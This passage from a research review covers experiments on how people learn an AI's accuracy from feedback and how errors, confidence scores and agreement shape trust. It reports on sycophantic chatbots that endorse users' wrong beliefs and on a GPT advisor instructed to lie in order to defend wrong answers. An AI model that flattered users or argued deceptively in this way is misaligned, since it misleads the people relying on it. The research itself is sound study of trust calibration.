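| Without the paths that a "no change" rule described best | 0.682 |
| Only paths with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only trials on which the report changed | 0.949 |

A slope of 1 would match the benchmark exactly. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from the last row that people either ignore an outcome or learn from it almost perfectly, because that row selects trials by what the participant did. For example, suppose the benchmark rises by four points on each of two trials, while a participant's private belief rises by only two points each time. She leaves the slider alone after the first trial and moves it four points after the second. The slope is 1 on the trial where her report changed, although she learned at half the benchmark rate over both trials.

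An unchanged report also doesn't prove that the participant learned nothing. They may have rounded to a familiar number, become tired of answering, or thought a two-point change wasn't worth reporting. Biswas and colleagues can't separate these explanations from real inertia because their experiment wasn't designed to do so.

They also compared 18 rules that could have produced each ten-trial path. "No change" best described 233 of the 656 paths. But when they simulated paths from known rules, they correctly identified "no change" only 60% of the time and several other rules less than 20% of the time. Ten trials are too few to determine which rule a particular person followed.

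People were more likely to change their reports after more surprising outcomes. For example, someone who believed the AI was right 90% of the time was more likely to change their report after an error than after a success. When people did change their reports, they moved about a fifth of the way from their old belief to the outcome, counting a success as 100% and an error as 0%. Someone at 70% who changed their report would therefore drop by around 13 points after an error or rise by around 6 after a success. Self-confidence, AI literacy and a general tendency to trust automation did not reliably predict who left their reports unchanged.

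Some people never moved the slider in 30 trials. They saw outcomes just as surprising as everyone else did, but their estimates stayed about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy. People who moved the slider at least once started about 30 points off and were still about 21 points off at the end of each task, after ten outcomes.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people judged whether the person in an image was over 21, then judged again after seeing an AI's recommendation. They didn't change their answer in 78.6% of rounds, which suggests that unchanged reports are common in this kind of experiment. These answers were beliefs about the image, so they aren't direct evidence about how people learn accuracy. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at 67.6% on average, while it was right on 76.2% of the images.

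In the original study by Biswas and colleagues, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy carried over between tasks. People who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh, but carrying over part of an opinion makes sense if the user assumes that an AI that is good at grammar also tends to be good at planning trips. It would be a mistake to keep that opinion after the new task had shown otherwise. People who thought the AI was more accurate also accepted its answers more often.

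### Learning to correct a misleading confidence score

Many models report a confidence score with each answer, and the score is often consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people could learn to correct for this from outcomes alone. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's claim about which color had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

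The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence related to its accuracy differently. In the standard group, the AI was more often right than wrong when it reported more than 50% confidence. This threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when it reported higher confidence.

| Confidence score | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
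|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned in about nine minutes to correct for an AI that was always overconfident or always underconfident, but Li and Steyvers had made the task easy to learn. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time. Real confidence scores usually separate right from wrong answers less cleanly, so people would learn from outcomes more slowly.

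The reversed group had the most difficulty learning from outcomes. Its participants started below chance because they assumed that high confidence meant high accuracy. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who got no more than 60% right in the last 20 trials as a non-learner, which included 44% of the reversed group and less than 15% of each other group. This cut-off is rough, since someone who guessed every time would have about a one in eight chance of passing it, so some of the "learners" may have been lucky.

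According to the learning model that Li and Steyvers fitted, the non-learners mostly stopped using the confidence score rather than using it backwards. They had noticed that their first interpretation of the score was wrong but hadn't found the right one. Fifty outcomes were enough for people to adjust how much they discounted a signal, but for many they weren't enough to change a belief about what the signal meant.

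### Two exercises that drew attention to errors

If people learn from outcomes, training that shows them a model's mistakes should improve their judgment. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 234 people who tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI gave advice and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. Participants judged ten reviews with its help, did an exercise on eight more, then judged another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

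In the exercise, three of the four groups debugged the AI. They corrected its highlights by marking words as more genuine or more deceptive, and said whether its advice was right. The program then told them the correct answer and listed the corrections they had missed. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

Before the exercise, people in the debugging groups thought the AI had been right on about six of the ten reviews, so they already underrated it. Their estimates did not improve afterwards. The group that had seen the AI's errors first went from 6.0 to 5.6, and the other two groups hardly changed. Across the three groups, the switch fraction fell from 0.34 to 0.28, and the share of correct final answers fell from 67% to 63%. Only the fall in correct answers was statistically reliable in follow-up tests.

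The low starting estimate fits what people would get by counting agreements. Someone who is right on 60% of the reviews, with errors independent of the AI's, would agree with an 80% accurate model 56% of the time. The exercise could have corrected this estimate, but He and colleagues had picked its eight reviews so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four, to show its strengths and weaknesses equally. An ideal learner who started with an estimate of 60%, weighted as if it came from ten earlier cases, would have moved to 56% after this exercise. Her estimate would have ended further from the AI's true accuracy even though she learned correctly from the outcomes, because the eight reviews weren't typical of the AI's work. Fogliato and colleagues' practice cases have the same problem, and reliance fell after feedback there too.

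The exercise may not have caused the decline. He and colleagues compared the change in reliance across all four groups, including the one without feedback, and found no significant difference. Participants spent an average of 51 minutes on what should have taken 30, and rated the debugging as mentally demanding, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that kept the evidence equal and still found an effect. Participants saw 90 images in three rounds, with boxes that a supposed AI had drawn around human faces. Sometimes it missed a face or boxed something else. Anyone could see whether the boxes were right, so every image came with its own outcome feedback. All participants said whether the AI was correct. Half also had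 to fix its mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and the researchers told them that the AI would learn from these corrections between rounds. In fact the researchers had scripted all the boxes in advance.

The AI's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 80% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone therefore saw 18 errors in 90 images. After each round, participants estimated how accurate the AI had been.

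Honeycutt and colleagues analyzed data from 153 people. Those who corrected the AI gave lower estimates of its accuracy than those who only watched (p < 0.01), and trusted it less at the end. This happened whether the AI improved, got worse or stayed the same. The researchers had expected the opposite for people whose corrections seemed to work, because people tend to trust a team leader more when the leader takes their views into account.

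Their explanation is that people remember errors better than successes because fixing an error takes time and effort. The experiment didn't measure memory, and the extra work may instead have annoyed people. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in the accuracy estimates. A 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Honeycutt and colleagues cite, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. The two results are compatible, since a person may prefer a tool she can correct and still think less of it after correcting it many times.

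### Failures, early errors and recovery

In the drinking-glass experiment, Yu and colleagues found that one failure lowered trust by more than one success raised it. Yaniv and Kleinberger had seen a similar asymmetry with human advisers, and an ideal learner would show one too. If a learner expects 80% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of ten observed cases, the estimate should rise to 81.8% after a success and fall to 72.7% after a failure. The fall is four times as large as the rise because the failure is more surprising. The asymmetry is evidence of bias only if failures lower trust by more than this difference in surprise can explain.

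Biswas and colleagues come closest to such a test. After controlling for how far each outcome was from the person's belief, they found that people were still slightly less likely to change their reports after a success than after a failure (odds ratio 0.88). People may give failures slightly more weight, but the difference could also come from people whose reports were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

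Li and Steyvers found that people learned more from an overconfident AI's wrong answers and from an underconfident AI's right ones. They estimated learning rates, which describe how strongly a surprise changes a person's general trust in the AI. With the overconfident AI, the rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. People seem to have reacted more to whichever outcome contradicted the AI's confidence score, which a fixed dislike of errors can't explain.

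Early errors are harder to assess because they should change people's estimates more than late ones. After 30 more cases, the learner whose expectation was worth ten cases would hold it as firmly as if it were worth 40, and a failure would then lower her estimate from 80% only to 78%. Yu and colleagues did find that trust changed more slowly as people became familiar with a monitor, and in the data from Biswas and colleagues, people changed their reports on 36% to 37% of the first three trials and on roughly 29% to 33% of later ones. Neither pattern means that early errors do lasting damage, because an ideal learner's final estimate depends only on the number of successes and failures, not their order. An order effect exists only if people who saw the same outcomes in a different order end up with different opinions.

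Two experiments already described tested this directly. Honeycutt and colleagues gave everyone the same 18 errors, early for some and late for others, and found no significant effect of the order on final trust. In the experiment by He and colleagues, some people saw the AI's errors first and others saw its successes first. The groups didn't differ reliably, although the switch fraction fell from 0.39 to 0.29 in the group that started with errors, as it might if a bad first impression did lasting harm. Few people in any group matched or beat the AI's 80% accuracy afterwards (14 in the group that saw successes first, 9 in the group that saw errors first, and 11 in the group without any debugging). Both experiments had about 50 or 60 people for each order and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

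Other work does suggest that the timing of an AI's errors matters. In studies published in 2023 and 2024, Kahr and colleagues had people make a series of legal decisions with AI advice. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reports that trust in these studies depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation it gave, and when its errors occurred. He and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, as evidence that first impressions strongly affect people's trust in an AI and their estimates of its performance. The evidence is mixed, and settling the question would take an experiment with several hundred people and identical outcomes in each group.

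Trust recovers at least partly after an error. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people operated a simulated pasteurization plant with automatic controls. Their trust fell when a fault occurred and rose again shortly afterwards. Recovery should take longer when initial expectations are higher. The learner who dropped from 80% to 72.7% after one failure needs four successes in a row to get back to 80%, and someone who started at 90% would need nine to get back to 90%. A person who needs more than one or two correct answers to regain trust after an error may therefore be responding reasonably.

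People also noticed when a model changed. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants rated the improving AI as having improved far more than the constant one, and the declining AI as having got worse relative to the constant one. But their estimates didn't follow the changes exactly, since the gap between estimated and true accuracy shifted from round to round, depending on the direction of change. An ideal learner who assumed constant accuracy would also lag behind.

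### The limits of short sessions

Participants took nine minutes in Li and Steyvers' experiment, 14 in Honeycutt and colleagues', and 45 in Yu and colleagues'. De Jong points out that a single session can't show whether its effects last. Opinions that settle after 25 trials may drift again over a year, especially if the model fails in a new way. An exercise that makes people think critically on the first day may lose its effect with repetition, as security warnings do. But beliefs that barely moved in ten trials might become quite accurate after a thousand.

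The error rates in these experiments are also far higher than those of many tools in daily use. Researchers need errors to study how people react to them, so they use models that are wrong on 10% to 50% of cases. A model that is right 99% of the time would make no errors in 30 cases 74% of the time. People learning about such a model would mostly see correct answers, and would then have to decide what a single error means. These experiments provide little evidence of how they would react.

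Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of case, such as blurred scans or unusual loan applications, and an experienced user might learn to recognize them. Scattering errors at random also removes that possibility. In the drinking-glass task, every glass looked the same until the decision was over, so participants could learn only a single overall accuracy. Li and Steyvers' participants could learn when to believe the AI, but only from a score on the screen.

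Asking for a rating after every trial may also change what it measures. It reminds people to judge the model each time, which a busy user might not do, and it may tire them so that they repeat their last answer. Yu and colleagues suggested asking after every second trial so that sessions could last twice as long. Biswas and colleagues proposed varying how researchers ask for beliefs and paying people to report small changes, which would show how often people learn something without moving the slider.

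The feedback was also unusually good, because it was immediate, always correct and free. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues and of Li and Steyvers, participants had no knowledge of their own to compare with the model's, so they couldn't share its errors. These two experiments therefore don't test whether outcome feedback would stop people from overrating a model that makes the same mistakes they do.

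## Experiments with models that share or echo people's errors

Lu and Yin controlled how often a model agreed with people, as did Fogliato and colleagues. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, a 2022 study by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Claude Castelluccia and Krishna Gummadi, controlled where a model made its mistakes. Participants read the model's accuracy on earlier cases in the instructions, got case-by-case feedback in the first half of the experiment, and saw the model's score at the end of each half. They still rated equally accurate models differently, which suggests that information about outcomes did not stop them from judging a model by its resemblance to themselves.

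### Building models that err in different places

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues first had 305 people answer without advice to find out where people go wrong. About 100 people did each of three tasks, which had 50 cases each. One was the speed-dating task. In another, people read a defendant's age, sex and criminal record and predicted whether the defendant would commit a new crime within two years. In the third, they judged from a photograph whether a person was over or under 21. People averaged 59% correct on each of the first two tasks and 72% on the third.

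They then made simulated models, which they call decision aids, by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. The human-like aid was wrong on the cases people most often got wrong. The complementary aid, which they call "anti human-like", was wrong on the cases people most often got right. A third aid was wrong on randomly chosen cases.

For example, among the people who answered without advice, 89% predicted that defendant A would reoffend, and 94% predicted the same of defendant B, who had 12 earlier crimes. Only B reoffended. The human-like aid predicted that both would reoffend, so like most people it was wrong about A. The complementary aid predicted that neither would, so it was right about A and wrong about B.

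Each kind of aid came in two versions. One was as accurate as a majority vote of the people in the first experiment, which was 60% for reoffending, 64% for speed dates and 76% for ages. The other was right 84% of the time in every task. With three tasks and three error patterns, this made 18 aids. The less accurate version of the human-like aid in effect gave the majority's answer on every case, like Lu and Yin's high-agreement model.

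In the main experiment, 596 new participants each worked through 50 cases with one aid, answering before and after they saw its advice. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right. For the other 25, they got no feedback but won or lost ten cents per answer. At the end of each half, they estimated how many of the 25 cases the aid had got right and rated how useful and predictable it was. They saw the true score only afterwards.

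### Perceived accuracy of equally accurate aids

These are the average ratings over both halves, with usefulness and predictability on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Aid | Perceived accuracy | Usefulness | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 74% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Random errors | 72% | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Complementary | 68% | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Participants rated the human-like aid above the complementary one on all three measures (p < 0.001). Compared with the random aid, they rated the human-like aid reliably higher only for predictability, and they rated the complementary aid lower on all three measures.

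Assuming that the groups were of similar size, the aids were right on about 75% of cases on average. So participants with the human-like aid estimated its accuracy nearly correctly, while those with the complementary aid underrated theirs by about two cases in 25. The better aids were about 17 percentage points more accurate than the others on average, and participants rated them 14.5 points higher. People therefore learned roughly how good their aid was from the feedback, with a smaller error that depended on which cases the aid got wrong.

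Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that mistakes few people would make look more serious. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that a system may make the errors a person might make but must avoid absurd ones. Participants may remember the complementary aid's failures on obvious cases better than forgivable ones, and so recall more failures than there were. The experiment didn't test what people remembered.

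### More disagreement, less persuasion

The aids also differed in how often they contradicted people and in how often people then gave way:

| Aid | Initial disagreements per 100 cases | Switch fraction | Switches per 100 cases | Switch fraction, aid right | Switch fraction, aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26 | 43% | 11 | 47% | 34% |
| Random errors | 44 | 31% | 14 | 37% | 21% |
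| Complementary | 57 | 26% | 15 | 36% | 12% |

The human-like aid was much more likely than the complementary aid to change people's minds when it contradicted them. But the complementary aid contradicted people more than twice as often, so it changed more decisions in total. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). The agreement fraction would have been misleading here. Participants' final answers matched the human-like aid in 84% of cases and the complementary aid in 58%, mainly because their first answers already matched.

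The complementary aid also improved people's decisions slightly more (p < 0.05). By a rough calculation from the published averages, accuracy rose from about 63% by 6 or 7 percentage points with the human-like aid and by 9 or 10 with the complementary one. Accepting every answer from either aid would have raised accuracy by about 12 points.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that people came closer to the best accuracy the pair could reach when they had the human-like aid (p < 0.001). They measured this by how often people finished with the right answer when at least one of the two, the person's first answer or the aid's, was right. This comparison favors the human-like aid because it includes cases where both were right from the start and nobody had to choose. Among disagreements alone, the same rough calculation suggests that people finished with the right answer 52% of the time with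 the human-like aid and 56% with the complementary one.

People also seem to have separated good advice from bad at least as well with the complementary aid as with the random one. They accepted about as much of its good advice and much less of its bad advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues see no evidence that the type of error helped people tell good advice from bad, but their regression shows a significant difference in favor of the complementary aid over the random one (p < 0.01). That difference would make sense, because the complementary aid's bad advice came on cases that people found easy.

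### Why feedback did not remove the difference

In Lu and Yin's 2021 experiment, agreement no longer had a detectable effect on reliance once participants had a single accuracy figure. Participants in the 2022 study had such a figure and case-by-case feedback, but they still followed the human-like aid more readily.

The ratings in the two studies don't conflict, because an agreeing model also kept its higher ratings in Lu and Yin's experiment, at least when the figure was 80%. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants also had some preference for agreeing advisers even when they received feedback.

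Differences in the cases used to measure reliance may explain the reliance results. In the second phase of Lu and Yin's study, everyone saw the same ten cases with the same advice. In the 2022 study, each aid kept its own pattern of errors throughout, so participants disagreed with different aids about different cases. Suppose that 90% of people get a case right. If the human-like aid is also right, it contradicts only the 10% who got it wrong, some of whom were probably guessing. A complementary aid that gets the case wrong contradicts the other 90%, many of whom are sure of their answer. People would switch more often with the human-like aid even if they trusted both equally. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between cases, but not for whether a participant had given the common answer.

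Another possible reason is that case-by-case feedback shows a person each time the aid missed something she found easy, which could make a complementary aid look worse than a summary would. The same pattern still appeared in the second half of the 2022 experiment, after everyone had seen a summary for the first 25 cases, so a summary doesn't cancel the effect once people have seen the errors themselves.

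Sample size explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Lu and Yin had about 233 people at each level of agreement, and the 2022 study had about 199 for each kind of aid. The gap in agreement was about 30 percentage points in both. The 2022 study measured reliance more precisely, with 50 decisions per person instead of ten. But Lu and Yin didn't just miss a small effect, because the difference between their two 80% groups was slightly in the opposite direction.

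The difference in cases therefore seems the most likely explanation for the gap in reliance, and better memory for surprising errors is a reasonable explanation for the gap in ratings. An experiment could test both by giving participants case-by-case feedback on either a human-like or a complementary aid, then showing them all the same new cases with the same advice.

Later work makes it less certain that people penalize a model more for failing on easy cases. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make errors on tasks that people find either easy or hard, and then bid for the right to use it. Participants used the tool less when it made more errors. The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more, because they make a tool harder to predict. An exploratory analysis found this effect concentrated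 among participants who rarely consume AI-related content. People who already expect AI to fail on some easy tasks may not be deterred when it does.

### How often real models share people's errors

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues designed their aids to be at the two extremes, so their results matter in practice only to the extent that real models resemble one or the other. Counting how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong can't show how close the model is to either extreme, because two accurate judges will usually both be right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the example of two judges who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors. They are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of cases.

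Researchers therefore use error consistency, which subtracts the overlap that independent errors would produce:

$$\text{error consistency} = \frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}{1 - \text{expected overlap}}.$$

Overlap here is the share of cases that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong. An error consistency of 1 means that they are always right and wrong on the same cases, 0 means that they overlap no more than chance would predict, and a negative value means that each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

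*LAION-C* (2025), a test of image-recognition models on images unlike those they learned from, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. A rough calculation gives about 0.4 for the human-like aid in the 2022 experiment, around 0 for the random aid and −0.3 for the complementary one. These vision models therefore fall between the random and the human-like aid.

Even the low end of this range could mislead someone who learns a model's accuracy from agreement alone. Suppose she and the model are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9% of cases. At an error consistency of 0.15, both are wrong in about 12% of cases and they agree in 64%. If she assumed independent errors, she would infer from this agreement that the model was right 86% of the time. At 0.45, both are wrong in about 18% of cases and they agree in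 77%, which is more often than she would agree with a perfect model (70%).

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the error consistency between pairs of human observers averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so people differ from one another too. *LAION-C* used different images, so comparing the two papers' figures can't show exactly how much more people resemble each other than they resemble models. Still, these results suggest that a human colleague's agreement can be as poor a guide to accuracy as a model's.

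Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared language models' wrong answers with students' on 3,202 four-option exam questions, each answered by at least 50 students. Students got 60.5% right on average. When a model answered by letter and was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected from choosing randomly among the wrong options. The share fell to between 39% and 44% when the researchers instead scored the text of each answer separately. So agreement on a multiple-choice question is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if wrong answers were spread evenly, but stronger than if everyone who erred chose the same one.

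The models differed much more in how many errors they made than in what type. The smallest model Liu and colleagues tested got 1,781 questions wrong when choosing by letter, and the largest got 435 wrong, or 14% of the questions. The largest model's mistakes were at least as typical of students as the smallest model's, but it made far fewer that students could share. These were open models released in 2024, and current models are considerably stronger.

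Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday situations. In one problem, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often got this wrong, though they did well when the soup was on the stove. People were right 71% of the time. The model that best matched them was right 61% of the time, and its average performance on each type of problem correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right more often, at 90% and 87%, but matched people's responses less well.

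The human errors weren't just carelessness. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave 70 other participants a second try at problems they had failed, they tended to fail them again. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that language models' mistakes fell into similar categories to people's on 56 reasoning tasks that both had sometimes failed. But this doesn't establish that a model and a particular user fail on the same cases, which is what the shared error rate measures.

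The overlap in errors therefore matters most when a model is about as accurate as its user. On yes-or-no questions, a person who is right 71% of the time can agree with a model that is right 90% of the time in at most 81% of cases, even if she also makes every mistake the model makes. If she took her agreement rate as the model's accuracy, she would underestimate it.

### Agreement that the user produces

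All the aids in the 2022 experiment had fixed answers, so even the human-like one could correct people. It contradicted them in about a quarter of cases and was right in nearly three quarters of those disagreements. Sycophancy removes this benefit. In the extreme case, a chatbot repeats whatever the user has said, right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule its agreement should not change her opinion of the answer or of the chatbot.

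No widely used chatbot goes that far, but many adjust their answers to the user's. According to Batista and Griffiths, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues found that models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief an average of 63.7% of the time when the user simply stated it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much sycophancy can vary within one model. They gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions, which told it to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree even against the facts. A fourth version had no special instructions. They tested each version on neutral exam questions, on questions where a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer, and on conflicts described once from each side:

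| Version | Right on neutral questions | Right after repeated challenges | Took both sides of the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Gently supportive | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Agreement first | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The first two columns use different questions, so only the differences between versions are comparable. A summary accuracy figure based on neutral questions would be almost the same for all four versions and would not show users how each one behaves once they have stated an opinion. To show this, the summary would have to cover cases where users had stated an opinion, including opinions that were wrong.

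### Trust in sycophantic models

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust a sycophantic chatbot more. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The models told people they were not at fault in 51% of cases where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong.

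In the first of two preregistered experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a chatbot response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot about 9% higher for quality in both experiments and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They trusted its ability and reliability 6% more in the first experiment and 8% more in the second (p < 0.001). They also became more convinced that they had been in the right.

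People gave little sign of noticing the difference, describing the chatbot with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often in both groups. The size of the effect depends on the comparison. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, so it was a critic rather than a neutral adviser. The experiment therefore can't show whether people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than an ordinary one or trusted the critic less than an ordinary one.

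Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four chatbots: an accuracy-first version, two sycophantic versions, and an ordinary version without special instructions. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 on average and in the ordinary version at 4.26. They did not trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one was already sycophantic. In separate tests, it matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

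This resembles the 2022 result for fixed aids, where people rated the complementary aid lower but didn't rate the human-like one as reliably more accurate than the random one. In both cases, the evidence that people penalize models that differ from them is stronger than the evidence that they reward extra agreement. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement. They also cite other work in which more agreement did not always increase trust; the effect depended on the task and on how the model expressed agreement.

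Neither experiment asked people how often the chatbot was right, and the questions mostly had no correct answer, so we can't tell from them how much users overestimate a sycophantic model's accuracy. The experiments also gave no outcome feedback, so it is unclear how much of the difference in trust would remain if people received it.

Batista and Griffiths used a task with a correct answer, to test their theory that examples chosen to fit a user's hypothesis raise confidence without bringing her closer to the truth. In their 2026 experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and how sure they were of it, and between rounds a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied how it chose these sequences:

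| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise their thinking, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The chatbot without instructions had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's hypotheses. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the true rule, and become more confident in the wrong guess.

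The large fall in confidence with random sequences was partly a sensible response to evidence that ruled out people's first guesses. The measured fall may also be somewhat inaccurate, because 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose hypotheses the chatbot confirmed. Naveed and Fain report that in a 2026 study by Bo and colleagues, novices doing a technical task with real consequences for the result had more trouble correcting their misconceptions when they worked with a sycophantic assistant.

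## Experiments with chatbots over repeated conversations

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Cameron Jones and four colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on whether outcome feedback teaches people to discount a chatbot that gives bad advice. Each participant had five conversations with the same assistant, and only some learned the right answer after each conversation.

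### Five conversations with one assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a full bath with a block of ice floating in it will spill over when the ice melts (it won't). Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

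A program then picked five of the questions for each participant. The participant discussed each one with "an advisor" for up to five minutes and answered it again. The advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. A helpful assistant defended the right answer in all of the first four conversations, a mixed assistant in two of them, and an unhelpful assistant in none.

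In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer, whatever its record. The share of people it persuaded there is therefore a switch fraction, with one decision per person:

| Experiment | People advised by a model | Fifth question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | One they felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
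| 2 | 128 students | One they felt unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | The right answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | The right answer they were surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults | One they felt sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed an assistant more if it had been right before, but without feedback its record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the gap between 38% and 48% favored the unhelpful assistant, but it wasn't significant (p = 0.35).

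The first two experiments took place at different times, so their results might have differed because different people took part. The third avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to receive feedback or no feedback, and the same pattern appeared.

In the third experiment, the assistant was always wrong in the fifth conversation, even if it had been helpful until then. So the 67% are people who had learned to trust the assistant from its good record, and whom it then talked out of a correct answer. In the first experiment, where the assistant was right in half of the fifth conversations, participants' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

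### Whether reliance only falls

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved itself. In the first conversation, across the first two experiments, it persuaded 84% of the people it rightly contradicted and 57% of those it wrongly contradicted. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, these rates did not change systematically over the first four conversations. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, the mixed assistant persuaded people in 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. The unhelpful assistant's rate fell from 56% to 35%, and the helpful one's rose from 80% to 95%.

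The researchers conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it when they see errors, rather than gaining it when they see successes. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, but trust had little room to rise in them, since about nine in ten people followed the assistant even without feedback. The third experiment used questions on which people felt sure of their answers, and there feedback seems to have both raised and lowered trust. The helpful assistant persuaded 67% of people with feedback and 38% without it. With about 50 people in each group, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The unhelpful assistant persuaded 21% of people with feedback and 48% without it.

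Part of the rise may have come from participants losing confidence in their own answers. The first four questions always included two that the participant had confidently answered wrong, and feedback on these mistakes gave everyone a reason to doubt their other confident answers. An ideal learner who expected the assistant to be 80% accurate, and gave that expectation the weight of ten cases, would raise her estimate to 86% after four correct answers. If she had also concluded that her own confident answers were right only half the time, she should have followed the assistant on the fifth question.

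Comparison with the same learner suggests that the 61% who followed the unhelpful assistant in the first experiment had not necessarily failed to learn. After four errors, her estimate of the assistant's accuracy would fall from 80% to 57%. Participants reported 21% confidence in their own answer to the fifth question, on a scale where 0% meant having no idea, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. She would therefore have considered the assistant's answer and her own about equally reliable, and following the assistant about half the time would have been reasonable.

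She would conclude something different if she suspected the assistant was wrong on purpose. With only two options, an adviser who always defends the wrong answer is as useful as one who is always right, because she can choose the other option. Participants who had worked with the unhelpful assistant in the first experiment rated accidental error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely explanations for its mistakes (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). They knew it was often wrong but not why, so they couldn't know whether to ignore its advice or reverse it.

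### Why counting agreements could not help

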